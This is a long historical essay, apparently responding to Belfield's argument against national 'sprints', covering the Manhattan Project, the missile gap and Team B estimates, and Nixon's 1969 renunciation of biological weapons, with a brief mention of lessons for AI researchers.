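Belfield treats the Manhattan Project as a mistaken "sprint", or national crash effort, which took about 0.4 per cent of American output in its peak year. His other main case is the supposed Soviet missile lead of the late 1950s, which the defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg helped to counter, and later regretted doing so. Belfield thinks the physicists' advocacy and labour brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. He suggests that international control might have had better prospects if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. This is guesswork, as he partly admits, and two hostile countries could also have acquired the bomb at the same time if it had arrived in the mid-1950s.

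Whether the scientists were wrong depends on the date. In 1939 fission had just been discovered in Germany, which had some of the world's best physicists and whose army was about to start a programme. Einstein described a bomb only as a possibility, and a reasonable person with his information could well have signed the letter. One reader of the essay similarly noted that, without hindsight, nobody could rule out that a murderous regime would get the bomb first. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a shorter version of his argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, goes further and calls them "surely right" to sprint in 1942. Another reader asked whether the tragedy was the letter or the decision to carry on after the German programme had faded. The second seems closer to the truth.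 A small chance of a terrible outcome could justify the programme only while that chance remained, and by the end of 1944 the people in charge knew it had gone.

Belfield draws three lessons for AI researchers who might one day support a similar sprint. (Calls for an AI Manhattan Project became prominent two years later.) They should make sure that a rival really is racing, be careful when someone demands secrecy, and not give up their influence too easily. A reader objected to the third lesson, arguing that the physicists had used their influence very effectively, but for a mistaken goal. Belfield replied that scientists should not join a campaign for a sprint because they think the sprint is inevitable, and that they can leave if the reason for it disappears, as Rotblat did.

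The hydrogen bomb is a hard test of this advice, and Belfield mentions it only briefly. Oppenheimer's committee did roughly what he recommends. Its members consulted an intelligence official about the Soviet programme, asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, and used all the standing they had. They lost, partly because the United States was in a race with the Soviet Union. Belfield observes that the opponents worked on the weapon anyway. If they had resigned, the work might have slowed, although Teller and others were eager to take over.

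Another reader objected that both of Belfield's main examples support his conclusion, while he mentions underestimates of rivals only in passing, such as the American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Two chosen cases cannot show how often sprints are mistaken. Belfield accepted this and said he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to establish a pattern. He suspected that countries overestimate their rivals more often than they underestimate them, because fear and the search for funding both encourage overestimates, but he had not counted the cases and wanted someone else to do so.

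## The missile gap of 1957–1961 and the Team B exercise of 1976

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. On 4 October the same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The United States had not yet done either. The missile test mattered more to the military, but RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) calls Sputnik the more dramatic symbol because Americans could see it in the night sky.

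Sputnik proved that Soviet engineers had a rocket powerful enough to reach American cities. It did not show how many such rockets the Soviet Union would build, or whether this one would make a good weapon. The rocket was in fact a poor weapon. It was huge, its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and it needed so much ground equipment that the Soviets deployed it at only one operational location, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and declassified documents. Over the next four years, many Americans nevertheless came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in ICBMs.

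### The Gaither Report

In April 1957, months before Sputnik, President Dwight Eisenhower's National Security Council asked for several studies of civil defence, mainly to help it decide whether to build fallout shelters. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on one of these studies records that more than ninety people took part. The panel's chairman was H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped set up the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mostly for the Air Force. The panel was also asked to study the forces meant to deter an attack, and it gave these top priority. It presented its report on 7 November, four days after the Soviets sent a dog into orbit.

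The panel was most worried about the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the bomber force that would have to strike back after a Soviet attack. The bombers stood in the open on a limited number of airfields, so a fairly small missile force might destroy them before they took off. The panel thought this danger could become critical in 1959 or early 1960. According to the text in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), the panel wanted SAC to keep perhaps 500 aircraft ready to leave at short notice and to spread the rest over more airfields. It also wanted the first American ICBM force to grow from the planned 80 missiles to 600, and the shorter-range force from 60 to 240. These measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and shelters and defences for the population would cost another $25 billion. The defence budget was then $38 billion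 a year.

To its credit, the panel admitted that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, and it urged the government to take risks to get more. It was less careful about Soviet intentions. It reported finding no evidence "to refute the conclusion that USSR intentions are expansionist", which puts the burden of proof on anyone who doubted that conclusion and comes close to one of Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation.

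Eisenhower raised defence spending slightly but did not adopt the rest of the programme. His budget officials calculated that the shelters would leave a deficit of $19 billion, and that the panel's contingency items would raise it to $36 billion over five years, according to White House minutes in the advocacy group ICAAD's online archive. He also had reason to distrust the forecasts because the intelligence agencies had recently made a very similar mistake.

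In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers in an air display over Moscow. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice that many, used the factory's floor space to estimate how quickly it could build more, and expected around 500 by the early 1960s. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whose chapter on the missile gap Bird and Bird reprint, CIA economists refuted this forecast by studying photographs of the bombers' tail numbers. They found endings such as 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten.

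If the economists were right, the Soviets were not trying very hard to build the fleet that the Air Force thought they wanted. After Sputnik, analysts could avoid that conclusion by supposing that Moscow had switched from bombers to missiles. In November 1957 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint forecast, predicted that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they hurried. According to Kaplan, no solid evidence supported the number. Air Force intelligence had taken the 500 from the bomber forecast and applied it to missiles. Eisenhower later had an aide find out what had happened to the missing bombers, and the answer made him more confident in resisting the alarm about missiles.

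### The leaks, the columnist and the candidate

The Gaither Report was top secret, but some of its conclusions, including the alarming ones about Soviet missiles, soon reached the press. People who disliked the CIA's findings leaked more information. By the summer of 1958 the agency had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force colonel, told Senator Stuart Symington that the real number was much higher and that someone was keeping it from Allen Dulles, the CIA's director. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas, the first American ICBM. Symington was a former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to run for president. Dulles met both men in August and had the claim investigated, but his staff found nothing to support it and suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

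Lanphier's one good point was that six tests could not lead to 100 Soviet ICBMs within a year or two, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was reliable. He concluded that the CIA had missed some tests, but the forecast of 100 missiles could equally have been wrong. Over the following months the CIA reluctantly came to accept that it was.

The most detailed public figures came from the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop, who claimed in July 1958 to be giving American intelligence estimates. *The Growing Missile Gap* (Phillips, 1959) repeated his figures, which gave the Soviets 100 ICBMs in 1959 against none for the United States, 500 against 30 in 1960, and 2,000 against 130 in 1963. Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general, noted that Pentagon sources thought these figures generous to the Soviets, but he saw "every reason to believe" that the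 Soviets would reach them. He also wrote that the United States had located at least seven Soviet ICBM launching sites in western Russia. More than a year later, the CIA still could not identify one outside the test range.

A CIA memorandum by Grogan (1959) shows how the claims circulated. It lists Alsop's July column, then an article by Phillips that repeated its figures, and then a new column in which Alsop praised Phillips's article. A newspaper reader could easily have taken Alsop and Phillips for independent sources.

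Alsop seems to have been sincere. In a later interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he recalled that American defence cuts had preceded the Korean War, and said that every time the United States reduced its forces, "Stalin started forward." Someone who believed that would naturally think it safer to overestimate the Soviets.

John F. Kennedy, then a senator from Massachusetts, took up the warning that August. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* (Kennedy, 1958), he put the most dangerous years at 1960 to 1964, when the Soviets would have several times as many missiles as the United States. He accepted that the Americans would still have enough weapons to devastate the Soviet Union, but he feared that too few would survive a surprise attack, and that Moscow could use its advantage for blackmail and small wars without firing a missile. He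 blamed Eisenhower for fitting strategy to the budget, and asked for more tanker aircraft, faster work on the Polaris submarine missile and the Minuteman ICBM, and more transport for limited wars. He also said that a country at a temporary disadvantage should first work for "a reduction of armaments", though people repeated the phrase "missile gap" for much longer than they did this proposal.

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* finds that Kennedy "consistently mischaracterized the strategic trend lines", judging by what is now known about the numbers. This does not settle whether he knew better at the time. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Dulles briefed Kennedy on the missile gap during the 1960 campaign, but leaves it to other historians to find out whether Kennedy then toned down his speeches. Dulles could not have told him that the gap was imaginary,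 because in August 1960 the CIA itself still expected 150 Soviet launchers by the middle of 1961.

### Looking for the missiles

The best evidence at first came from the U-2, a spy plane that had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 at heights Soviet fighters could not reach. Analysts reasoned that ICBMs had to be near a railway because they were too heavy to move by road, so the pilots photographed railway lines. They found the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan but no missile bases. But much of the country remained unphotographed, partly because Eisenhower had halted the flights for sixteen months in response to Soviet protests and in the hope of arms talks.

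The Air Force had its own list of suspected bases, which it shared with the other agencies only under pressure. By April 1960 a joint working group had reviewed about 95 places. Apart from Tyuratam, it rated four as possible bases and none as probable. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the most likely areas, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

In August 1960 Corona, the first American spy satellite, returned film covering more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but they improved over the next year, and suspected missile sites turned out to be something else or barely begun. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was bluffing and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed.

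The forecasts fell slowly until September 1961, when they dropped sharply. On 6 September officials wrote, in a memorandum published by the State Department, that their June figure of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high". Two weeks later they reduced it to between 10 and 25. Alsop published the gist of the secret new estimate within four days.

The table below compares the main forecasts. The figures come from the CIA history in Bird and Bird, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and two declassified estimates, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The 1957 figure is for missiles, and the others are for launchers. The last column gives the number CIA analysts later arrived at.

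| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Main or CIA figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Later found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | End of 1962 | 500 | No dissent | No dissent | Between 38 and 91 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of main range | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 4 |
| September 1961 | Present force | 10–25 | About 50 | No separate figure | 4 in mid-1961 |
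| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | Low end of main range | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | About 250 | No separate figure | 91 |

(Kaplan dates the lowest Army and Navy figures to February 1960, while the CIA history places them in August.)

### Why the error lasted

The early forecasts were mostly calculations of what the Soviets could build if they chose to, but senators and columnists read them as predictions. In January 1960 the new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, announced that there was no missile gap, based on new estimates of what the Soviets meant to do. This method was better, but the change looked like a trick. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who led the Senate Democrats, called Dulles to a hearing to explain "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed".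 Rovere (1960), writing from New York for British readers, said in *The Missile Gap* that the truth seemed "increasingly unattainable".

Johnson's suspicion was reasonable up to a point. A defence planner has to consider what an enemy could do, because an enemy's intentions can change faster than its capacity to build weapons. Gates's predecessor had accepted that the Soviets could soon have three times as many ICBMs as the United States. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* replied that anyone who accepted that ratio risked finding the real one much worse, because Americans had underestimated Soviet technology before. But an estimate of capability describes what an enemy could do if it chose to, and people who repeated the missile estimates tended to leave out that condition.

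Estimates of Soviet forces relied on assumptions about Soviet aims in place of evidence. The Air Force had calculated that an attack on the United States would take about 500 bombers, assumed that the Soviets wanted that capability, and so expected 500 bombers. In the August 1960 estimate, its intelligence chief argued that Soviet leaders would seek outright superiority rather than settle for deterrence, and that the steep growth in his forecast should continue to 1965 "lacking contradictory information". His Army counterpart objected that such information existed, since years of searching had found no bases and no troops in training. He thought that dismissing this as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

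Each new photograph that shows no missiles where they ought to be weakens the case for a large Soviet force, but no single photograph refutes it, so it is hard to know when to conclude that the missiles aren't there. Analysts at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which was even more alarmed than the rest of the Air Force, argued that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barns and monasteries. This made their theory impossible to refute, because they could count even a photograph of an empty field as confirmation.

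Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. That June, CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. The bluff was useful to him for a while, particularly in his attempts to force the Western powers out of Berlin, but it also helped his enemies justify a missile force that he could not match for years.

The armed services had money at stake. High estimates of Soviet missile numbers supported the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles of its own, while low ones left more money for the Army and Navy. The forecasts in the table follow these interests closely. The Army and Navy forecasts were much closer to the truth, but other agencies dismissed them, partly because those services stood to gain from low numbers and partly because the head of naval intelligence had for years refused to believe that the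 Soviets had an atomic bomb.

Few people could check the figures because the evidence was secret. Nobody in Congress knew about the U-2. When Symington told Eisenhower in August 1958 that his own intelligence agencies were misleading him, the president could answer only that the senator's sources did not know everything. Secrecy kept the White House from making a reassuring case in public but did not stop others from leaking alarming figures. In the Iraq debate of 2002, by contrast, the White House used secrecy to hide doubts about a threat.

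### Ellsberg at RAND

Secrecy also misled people who thought they were insiders. Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND around the peak of the scare. *Are you really in a race?* quotes his memoir, in which he describes working seventy-hour weeks among colleagues who believed they were literally trying to save the world. He and another young analyst didn't join the pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it.

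RAND's analysts tested their conclusions against Soviet attacks of 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. But after 1958 the CIA stopped sending the joint estimates to contractors, and RAND got its numbers from the Air Force. Kaplan writes that almost none of the analysts knew that other agencies' figures were lower, or that some had forecast only 50.

Ellsberg recalled learning in 1961 that the Soviets had "exactly four" ICBMs, against about forty American ones. Four matches the CIA's later count, but the estimates of June and September 1961 both gave higher numbers, so he may have been remembering a different document or a later finding. His main point, which doesn't depend on the exact number, was that the Soviets' best chance to gain the ability to disarm the United States was from 1959 to 1962, and they had not taken it. This "virtually demolished" his belief that they were pursuing world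 conquest as Hitler had.

In October 1961 Ellsberg contributed to a speech in which Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, let the Soviet government know that the United States had recognised its bluff. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev, provoked the largest nuclear test in history nine days later, and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The link to the test is doubtful, because Khrushchev had announced it on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. The link to Cuba is more plausible. Khrushchev could no longer pretend to have a large force of missiles that could reach the United States, and medium-range missiles in Cuba would have been a quick substitute.

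### Who gained, and what the gap explains

Kennedy won the 1960 election by about one-fifth of a percentage point of the popular vote, so almost any issue that helped him could have been decisive. The Air Force got a far larger missile force, and companies such as Convair got contracts. The CIA also gained a wider role in judging Soviet forces, under new directives issued after it helped correct both the bomber and the missile forecasts. Before the scare, the armed services had handled military intelligence, and the CIA had entered the field through economics and rocket science.

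Belfield estimates that the scare brought ICBMs forward by around five years. That seems too high, because Eisenhower had given the ICBM top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and the first American unit was in place in 1959. The scare probably had more effect on how many missiles the United States built than on how soon it had them. Bird and Bird credit the shock of 1957 with starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, along with federal aid for students. Kennedy then obtained more money for many of the weapons the Gaither panel had wanted, though Congress would not pay for a large shelter programme.

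The timing makes it difficult to attribute the whole increase to the missile gap. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he had found no gap, and the White House hurriedly contradicted him. The administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, most of which it approved after the September estimate had shown that the Soviets were not ahead. The United States ended up with more than 1,000 ICBMs, although the Gaither panel had asked for 600 when it believed the Soviets were ahead. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the Australian strategist Desmond Ball attributed the size of the force largely to bargaining with Congress and with the Air Force, which wanted far more missiles. Kennedy had also campaigned on American weakness, which made it hard for him to begin by cutting missiles.

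The people who raised the alarm had reasonable grounds for it. The Soviets had tested an ICBM first and claimed to be mass-producing it, and nobody could see most of their territory. The analysts who forecast a large force assumed that a country that kept testing a missile meant to deploy it. This was sensible but wrong, because the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to skip ahead to a smaller, more practical missile. Once the analysts had good photographs, their forecasts were accurate. In September 1961 they predicted 75 to 125 launchers by the middle of 1963, and there were 91. They also confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. The danger to America's allies was real, although the public argument was mostly about the danger to America.

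Some of the remedies were sound even though the forecast was wrong. Bombers parked in rows were vulnerable to even a small missile force, which the Soviets would eventually have. Spreading the bombers out, keeping some on alert and putting missiles in submarines made a surprise attack less tempting and reduced the pressure to fire first in a crisis. These measures made sense whether or not the Soviets had 500 ICBMs, but building missiles to match that imaginary force was much harder to justify.

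This defence explains the uncertainty in the estimates better than it explains how people reported that uncertainty. The CIA's drafters warned in August 1960 that their figures for later years were "highly tentative", whereas Alsop and Phillips gave exact numbers for each year.

### Team B

After 1961 the forecasters began to underestimate Soviet missile numbers instead of overestimating them. In March 1963 the agencies saw no sign that the Soviets were trying "to outstrip or even match" the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). By October 1972 the Soviets had 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to an estimate in a document published by The Black Vault, and the United States had 1,054. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, whose work at RAND had inspired much of the concern about SAC's bombers, accused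 the agencies of underestimating Soviet missile deployment year after year. For the 1960s, the charge had a good deal of truth.

It also suited opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow through trade and arms agreements. In April 1976 Senator William Proxmire's committee reprinted the Gaither Report as a caution, because officials were once again predicting Soviet superiority. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who advised the White House, had already responded to the agencies' record in a different way. In 1975 it asked for independent experts to write a rival estimate from the same secret evidence. William Colby, then director of the CIA, refused because he doubted that a temporary group could be more thorough. His successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the idea in May 1976.

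Three outside panels each studied one subject: Soviet air defences, missile accuracy or strategic objectives. The name "Team B" usually means the panel on strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, who had helped to write the Gaither Report, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms-control official. The panel acknowledged in its report of December 1976 that the organisers had deliberately picked people with "a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies held.

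Team B's one serious criticism of the CIA's analysts was that they were mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent thinks as they do. Many Americans believed that nobody could win a nuclear war and that both sides therefore wanted only enough weapons to deter one. But Soviet military writers discussed how to fight and survive such a war. Team B argued that the agencies counted weapons without asking what the Soviets wanted them for. It concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and might soon be able to act on it.

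The panel's method, however, meant that almost no finding could have reassured it. The clearest example is submarine detection, which navies usually do by sound. Team B was looking for signs that the Soviets had found another way, but it knew only of research, not of a working system. "The absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand," the members wrote, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that American intelligence had missed. SAC's analysts had reasoned in the same way about barns and monasteries. When the failure to find a weapon can be taken as a sign that it is hidden, the argument is circular, as was the later one about Saddam Hussein's weapons and intentions.

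Team B expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. *Killing Détente* (1998), the fullest critical account of the exercise, by the historian Anne Hessing Cahn, gives the actual number as 235. The panel saw no sign that the Soviet economy would hold back the build-up, but in 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976. No secret system for finding submarines ever came to light. A CIA review in 1989 found that every major estimate by the regular analysts from 1974 to 1986 had also overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. The agencies were therefore already too pessimistic when Team B criticised them for complacency.

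The panel was partly right about Soviet military thinking. *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), by John Hines and colleagues, drew on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials and confirmed that the military had prepared in earnest to fight a nuclear war. But the interviews also suggested that Soviet leaders dreaded such a war, and that Americans had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness. Team B gave too little weight to the possibility that the Soviets were preparing to survive a war they badly wanted to avoid.

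Pipes defended the exercise in the magazine *Commentary* in 1986. He argued that its purpose was to find out whether the same evidence could support a more pessimistic conclusion, so there was no point in recruiting people who agreed with the CIA. That is a reasonable way to test an estimate only if the challenge can come from either side. Nobody convened a third team to ask whether the evidence could support a more hopeful conclusion, and in 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the panel for representing a single school of opinion. The evidence about Soviet aims was so thin that the choice of panel members largely determined the panel's conclusion. During the missile gap, the Air Force had supplied most of the analysis and the CIA had slowly earned the standing to contradict it. In 1976 the CIA was the established authority, and its critics bypassed it by having the White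 House's advisers ask for other people to judge the evidence.

### The window of vulnerability

The press covered the exercise before the end of 1976, but the report itself stayed secret until 1992. For sixteen years the public could learn that eminent outsiders had found the CIA too complacent without being able to read how they had reached that view.

Several members carried the argument into politics. Nitze helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, which launched its campaign for higher defence spending days after Jimmy Carter won the 1976 election. Pipes joined the committee too, and in 1977 he published the essay "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in *Commentary*. The committee fought SALT II, Carter's arms treaty with Moscow, which the Senate never ratified.

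Its most effective idea was the "window of vulnerability". Proponents argued that by the early 1980s, large and accurate Soviet missiles would be able to destroy about nine-tenths of American ICBMs in their silos. The president would have only less accurate weapons left, suited to attacking cities, and would have to choose between surrender and a nuclear exchange that killed tens of millions of people on both sides. Nitze had published a version of this scenario in January 1976, so it did not originate with Team B. The panel gave it authority and added a claim about Soviet intentions, without which the arithmetic was not very frightening.

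The calculations also had weaknesses. The Soviets would have had to hit about a thousand silos almost simultaneously, in an attack they could never rehearse, and trust that no president would launch the missiles on warning of the attack. American submarines and bombers carried thousands of other warheads. In 1985 the CIA concluded that the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles in these calculations, was considerably less accurate than the agency had believed.

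Ronald Reagan, a member of the committee, made the window a theme of his 1980 campaign. He later gave government posts to dozens of other members, including Pipes and Nitze. In October 1981 he announced plans for 100 B-1 bombers, which Carter had cancelled, and 100 new MX ICBMs. The government had intended to protect the MX by moving it among many shelters, but the shelters were expensive and the western states that would have housed them objected. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, advised Reagan that no Soviet attack could destroy the silos, bombers and submarines together, so the deterrent did not depend on silos alone. It recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, whose vulnerability had been the main argument for building it. Congress eventually paid to deploy 50 of the missiles.

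## Biological weapons, 1969–1972: a warning that led to restraint

Between the missile gap and Team B, the United States gave up a whole class of weapon. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which are designed to spread disease, and promised to dispose of the American stockpile. He knew little about Soviet work on such weapons and did not wait for the Soviets to make the same promise.

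### What the trials had shown

The Army had worked on germ weapons since 1943, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In September 1950 a Navy ship released clouds of supposedly harmless bacteria off San Francisco, and the Army calculated that an attacker could expose nearly everyone in the city this way. Later trials used real diseases. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson describes how Seventh-day Adventists, who refused to bear arms, volunteered to catch tularemia, a bacterial infection curable with antibiotics. The Army learned the dose needed to infect a person, and from that how many aircraft it would need to attack a city.

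In the 1960s aircraft sprayed live agents over the Pacific towards caged monkeys on ships. After a trial of a bacterial toxin near Eniwetok Atoll in 1968, the testers calculated that one weapon could cover 2,400 square kilometres and make 30 per cent of susceptible people ill, according to a summary the Defense Department released decades later.

That was still a calculation, and nobody had tried such a weapon on a real city. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) said that a small quantity of germs could infect hundreds of square miles, but that the effects would be hard to confine to the target. The United States also had little to attack with. It had eight aircraft spray devices, but no large stock of dried agent and no missiles ready to carry one. Meselson has said he doubts that the armed forces ever formally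 adopted a biological weapon, but the 1969 paper recorded that they had adopted one warhead, for the Sergeant missile, without producing it in quantity. The whole programme cost about $36 million a year.

### Meselson's argument

In the summer of 1963 the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired Meselson to study nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them and asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. On a visit to Fort Detrick he noticed a tall building with fake windows. His guide, a colonel, told him that the Army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

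Meselson took the colonel's argument for building the weapon as a reason to stop. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that few countries could have them, which suited the United States. It could already destroy any enemy, so it had nothing to gain from "the introduction into the world of a super cheap strategic weapon", but poorer countries had a great deal to gain. If the Americans proved that anthrax worked, they would be doing expensive research for states that could not afford it.

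Meselson set out much of this case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 30 April 1969, in testimony published as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. The chairman, J. William Fulbright, asked whether the Soviets could explode anthrax over New York. Meselson replied that people would take days to fall ill, during which the United States could fire every missile it had. Senator Stuart Symington, who had campaigned on the missile gap a decade earlier, objected that the Americans might not know who had attacked them. Meselson agreed, but said the attacker would be risking its survival on their not finding out, against a country whose nuclear forces were untouched. When Fulbright suggested that germs might strengthen the American deterrent, Meselson said they would add nothing useful, and that stockpiling them would increase other countries' interest in them and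 weaken the barriers to their use.

Meselson also told the senators that nobody could say whether an anthrax bomb would work, because people's resistance to infection varies so much. But he thought that with enough research, a biological weapon might cover more ground than a hydrogen bomb of the same size. An unreliable weapon was useless to a country that already had hydrogen bombs, and more research might make it reliable enough to tempt a country without them.

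The arms control agency shared his worry about weaker states. A memorandum from the Johnson years, which the State Department later published, shows that the agency complained that neither the Pentagon's draft policy nor the State Department's paid enough attention to the spread of these weapons.

This kind of warning is awkward to give in public, because explaining that a weapon is cheap and deadly also advertises it. Meselson wrote mostly for private circulation, and he still thinks press articles about the danger may do more harm than good. A 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda, which a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, is some evidence for his view. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make.

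Meselson was unusually well placed to persuade Henry Kissinger in private. They had worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard and eaten lunch in the same kitchen. Soon after Nixon chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, they met by chance on an airport ramp, and Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing". Meselson promised him some papers. He also gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a lethal organism from space. Kissinger passed it on to the president and told Meselson that it made a big impression.

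### The review of 1969

By then there was a public controversy, mostly about chemical weapons. In March 1968 nerve gas from an Army test in Utah had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep. American troops were using tear gas and herbicides on a large scale in Vietnam, and Congress was considering restrictions. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates Nixon's order for one to 28 May 1969. Laird also told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", because it lumped the chemical and biological programmes together. Treating them separately allowed officials to give up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones.

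The review listed arguments for and against each option. The arguments for keeping lethal germ weapons were that they might deter others from using theirs, that the United States could not rebuild the capability quickly, and that the capability cost very little. The arguments against were that the effects were hard to control, that the United States did not need germ weapons to deter a germ attack, and that keeping them would limit its flexibility in arms control.

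In 1969 the reviewers had no reassuring intelligence about the Soviet Union. Information on its biological work was "much less firm" than on its chemical work, and the agencies agreed that the Soviets had everything they needed to develop biological weapons. When the Air Force had faced similar uncertainty about missiles, it had assumed that the Soviets would build as many as they could. The reviewers asked what the United States would do with germ weapons even if the Soviets had them, and found no very good answer. Kissinger's staff called the idea of biological deterrence or retaliation "doubtful at best" in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Laird's office recommended keeping only defensive research. Kissinger's staff thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff were the most likely to object.

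The National Security Council met on 18 November, and Nixon announced his decision a week later. The United States would give up all methods of biological warfare and confine its research to defence, such as vaccines. It would support a British draft treaty against the weapons, and Nixon would ask the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbade the use of gas and germs in war. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger also told a committee of under secretaries to review the remaining research every year. In public, Nixon said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction".

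Nixon had not made clear whether his new policy covered toxins, which are poisons made by living things but which a chemist might also synthesize, and officials disagreed. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, the State Department wanted to give them all up, and Kissinger proposed to ban only those that came from organisms. In *What Policy for Toxins?*, Meselson (1970) urged Kissinger to treat them all as biological weapons. He repeated a *Washington Post* editorial's point that a president who had renounced nerve gas could hardly accept botulism. Nixon gave up all toxins in February 1970. By Meselson's account, Kissinger told him afterwards that only the section on the president's authority and credibility had mattered.

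### How much the argument explains

Meselson considers the argument about cheap weapons irrefutable and thinks it persuaded Nixon. He told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Nixon had little hesitation once the matter reached him. The documents suggest that the argument had less influence on the decision to give up the weapons than on the effort to get similar promises from other countries. The reviewers noted that a limited germ capability "need not be expensive" and was within reach of countries with little industry, but they did not list this among the reasons for giving the weapons up. They wrote that if the United States was going to stop, it was in its interest to get others to make the same promise.

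Nixon's own reasoning seems to have been blunter. His speechwriter William Safire asked why the country should not keep a few germ weapons as a deterrent. "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," Nixon replied, according to Safire's memoir.

The decision on chemical weapons, made in the same review, is the best test of these explanations. Meselson's argument applied to them too. He told the senators that light mortar shells filled with nerve gas would help guerrillas more than governments, because guerrillas usually know where the government's troops are. But Nixon kept the lethal chemical stockpile, about 30,000 tons, and renounced only its first use. The armed forces had plans for chemical weapons, and there was good evidence that the Soviets did too. American analysts believed that about a third of the warheads for Soviet ground-launched battlefield missiles in a nuclear war would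 be chemical. Since Meselson's argument didn't persuade Nixon to give up chemical weapons, it probably wasn't decisive alone in the case of germ weapons. Their low military value was a large part of the reason he renounced them, and the protests over gas gave him a reason to act and a way to show good faith while giving up little.

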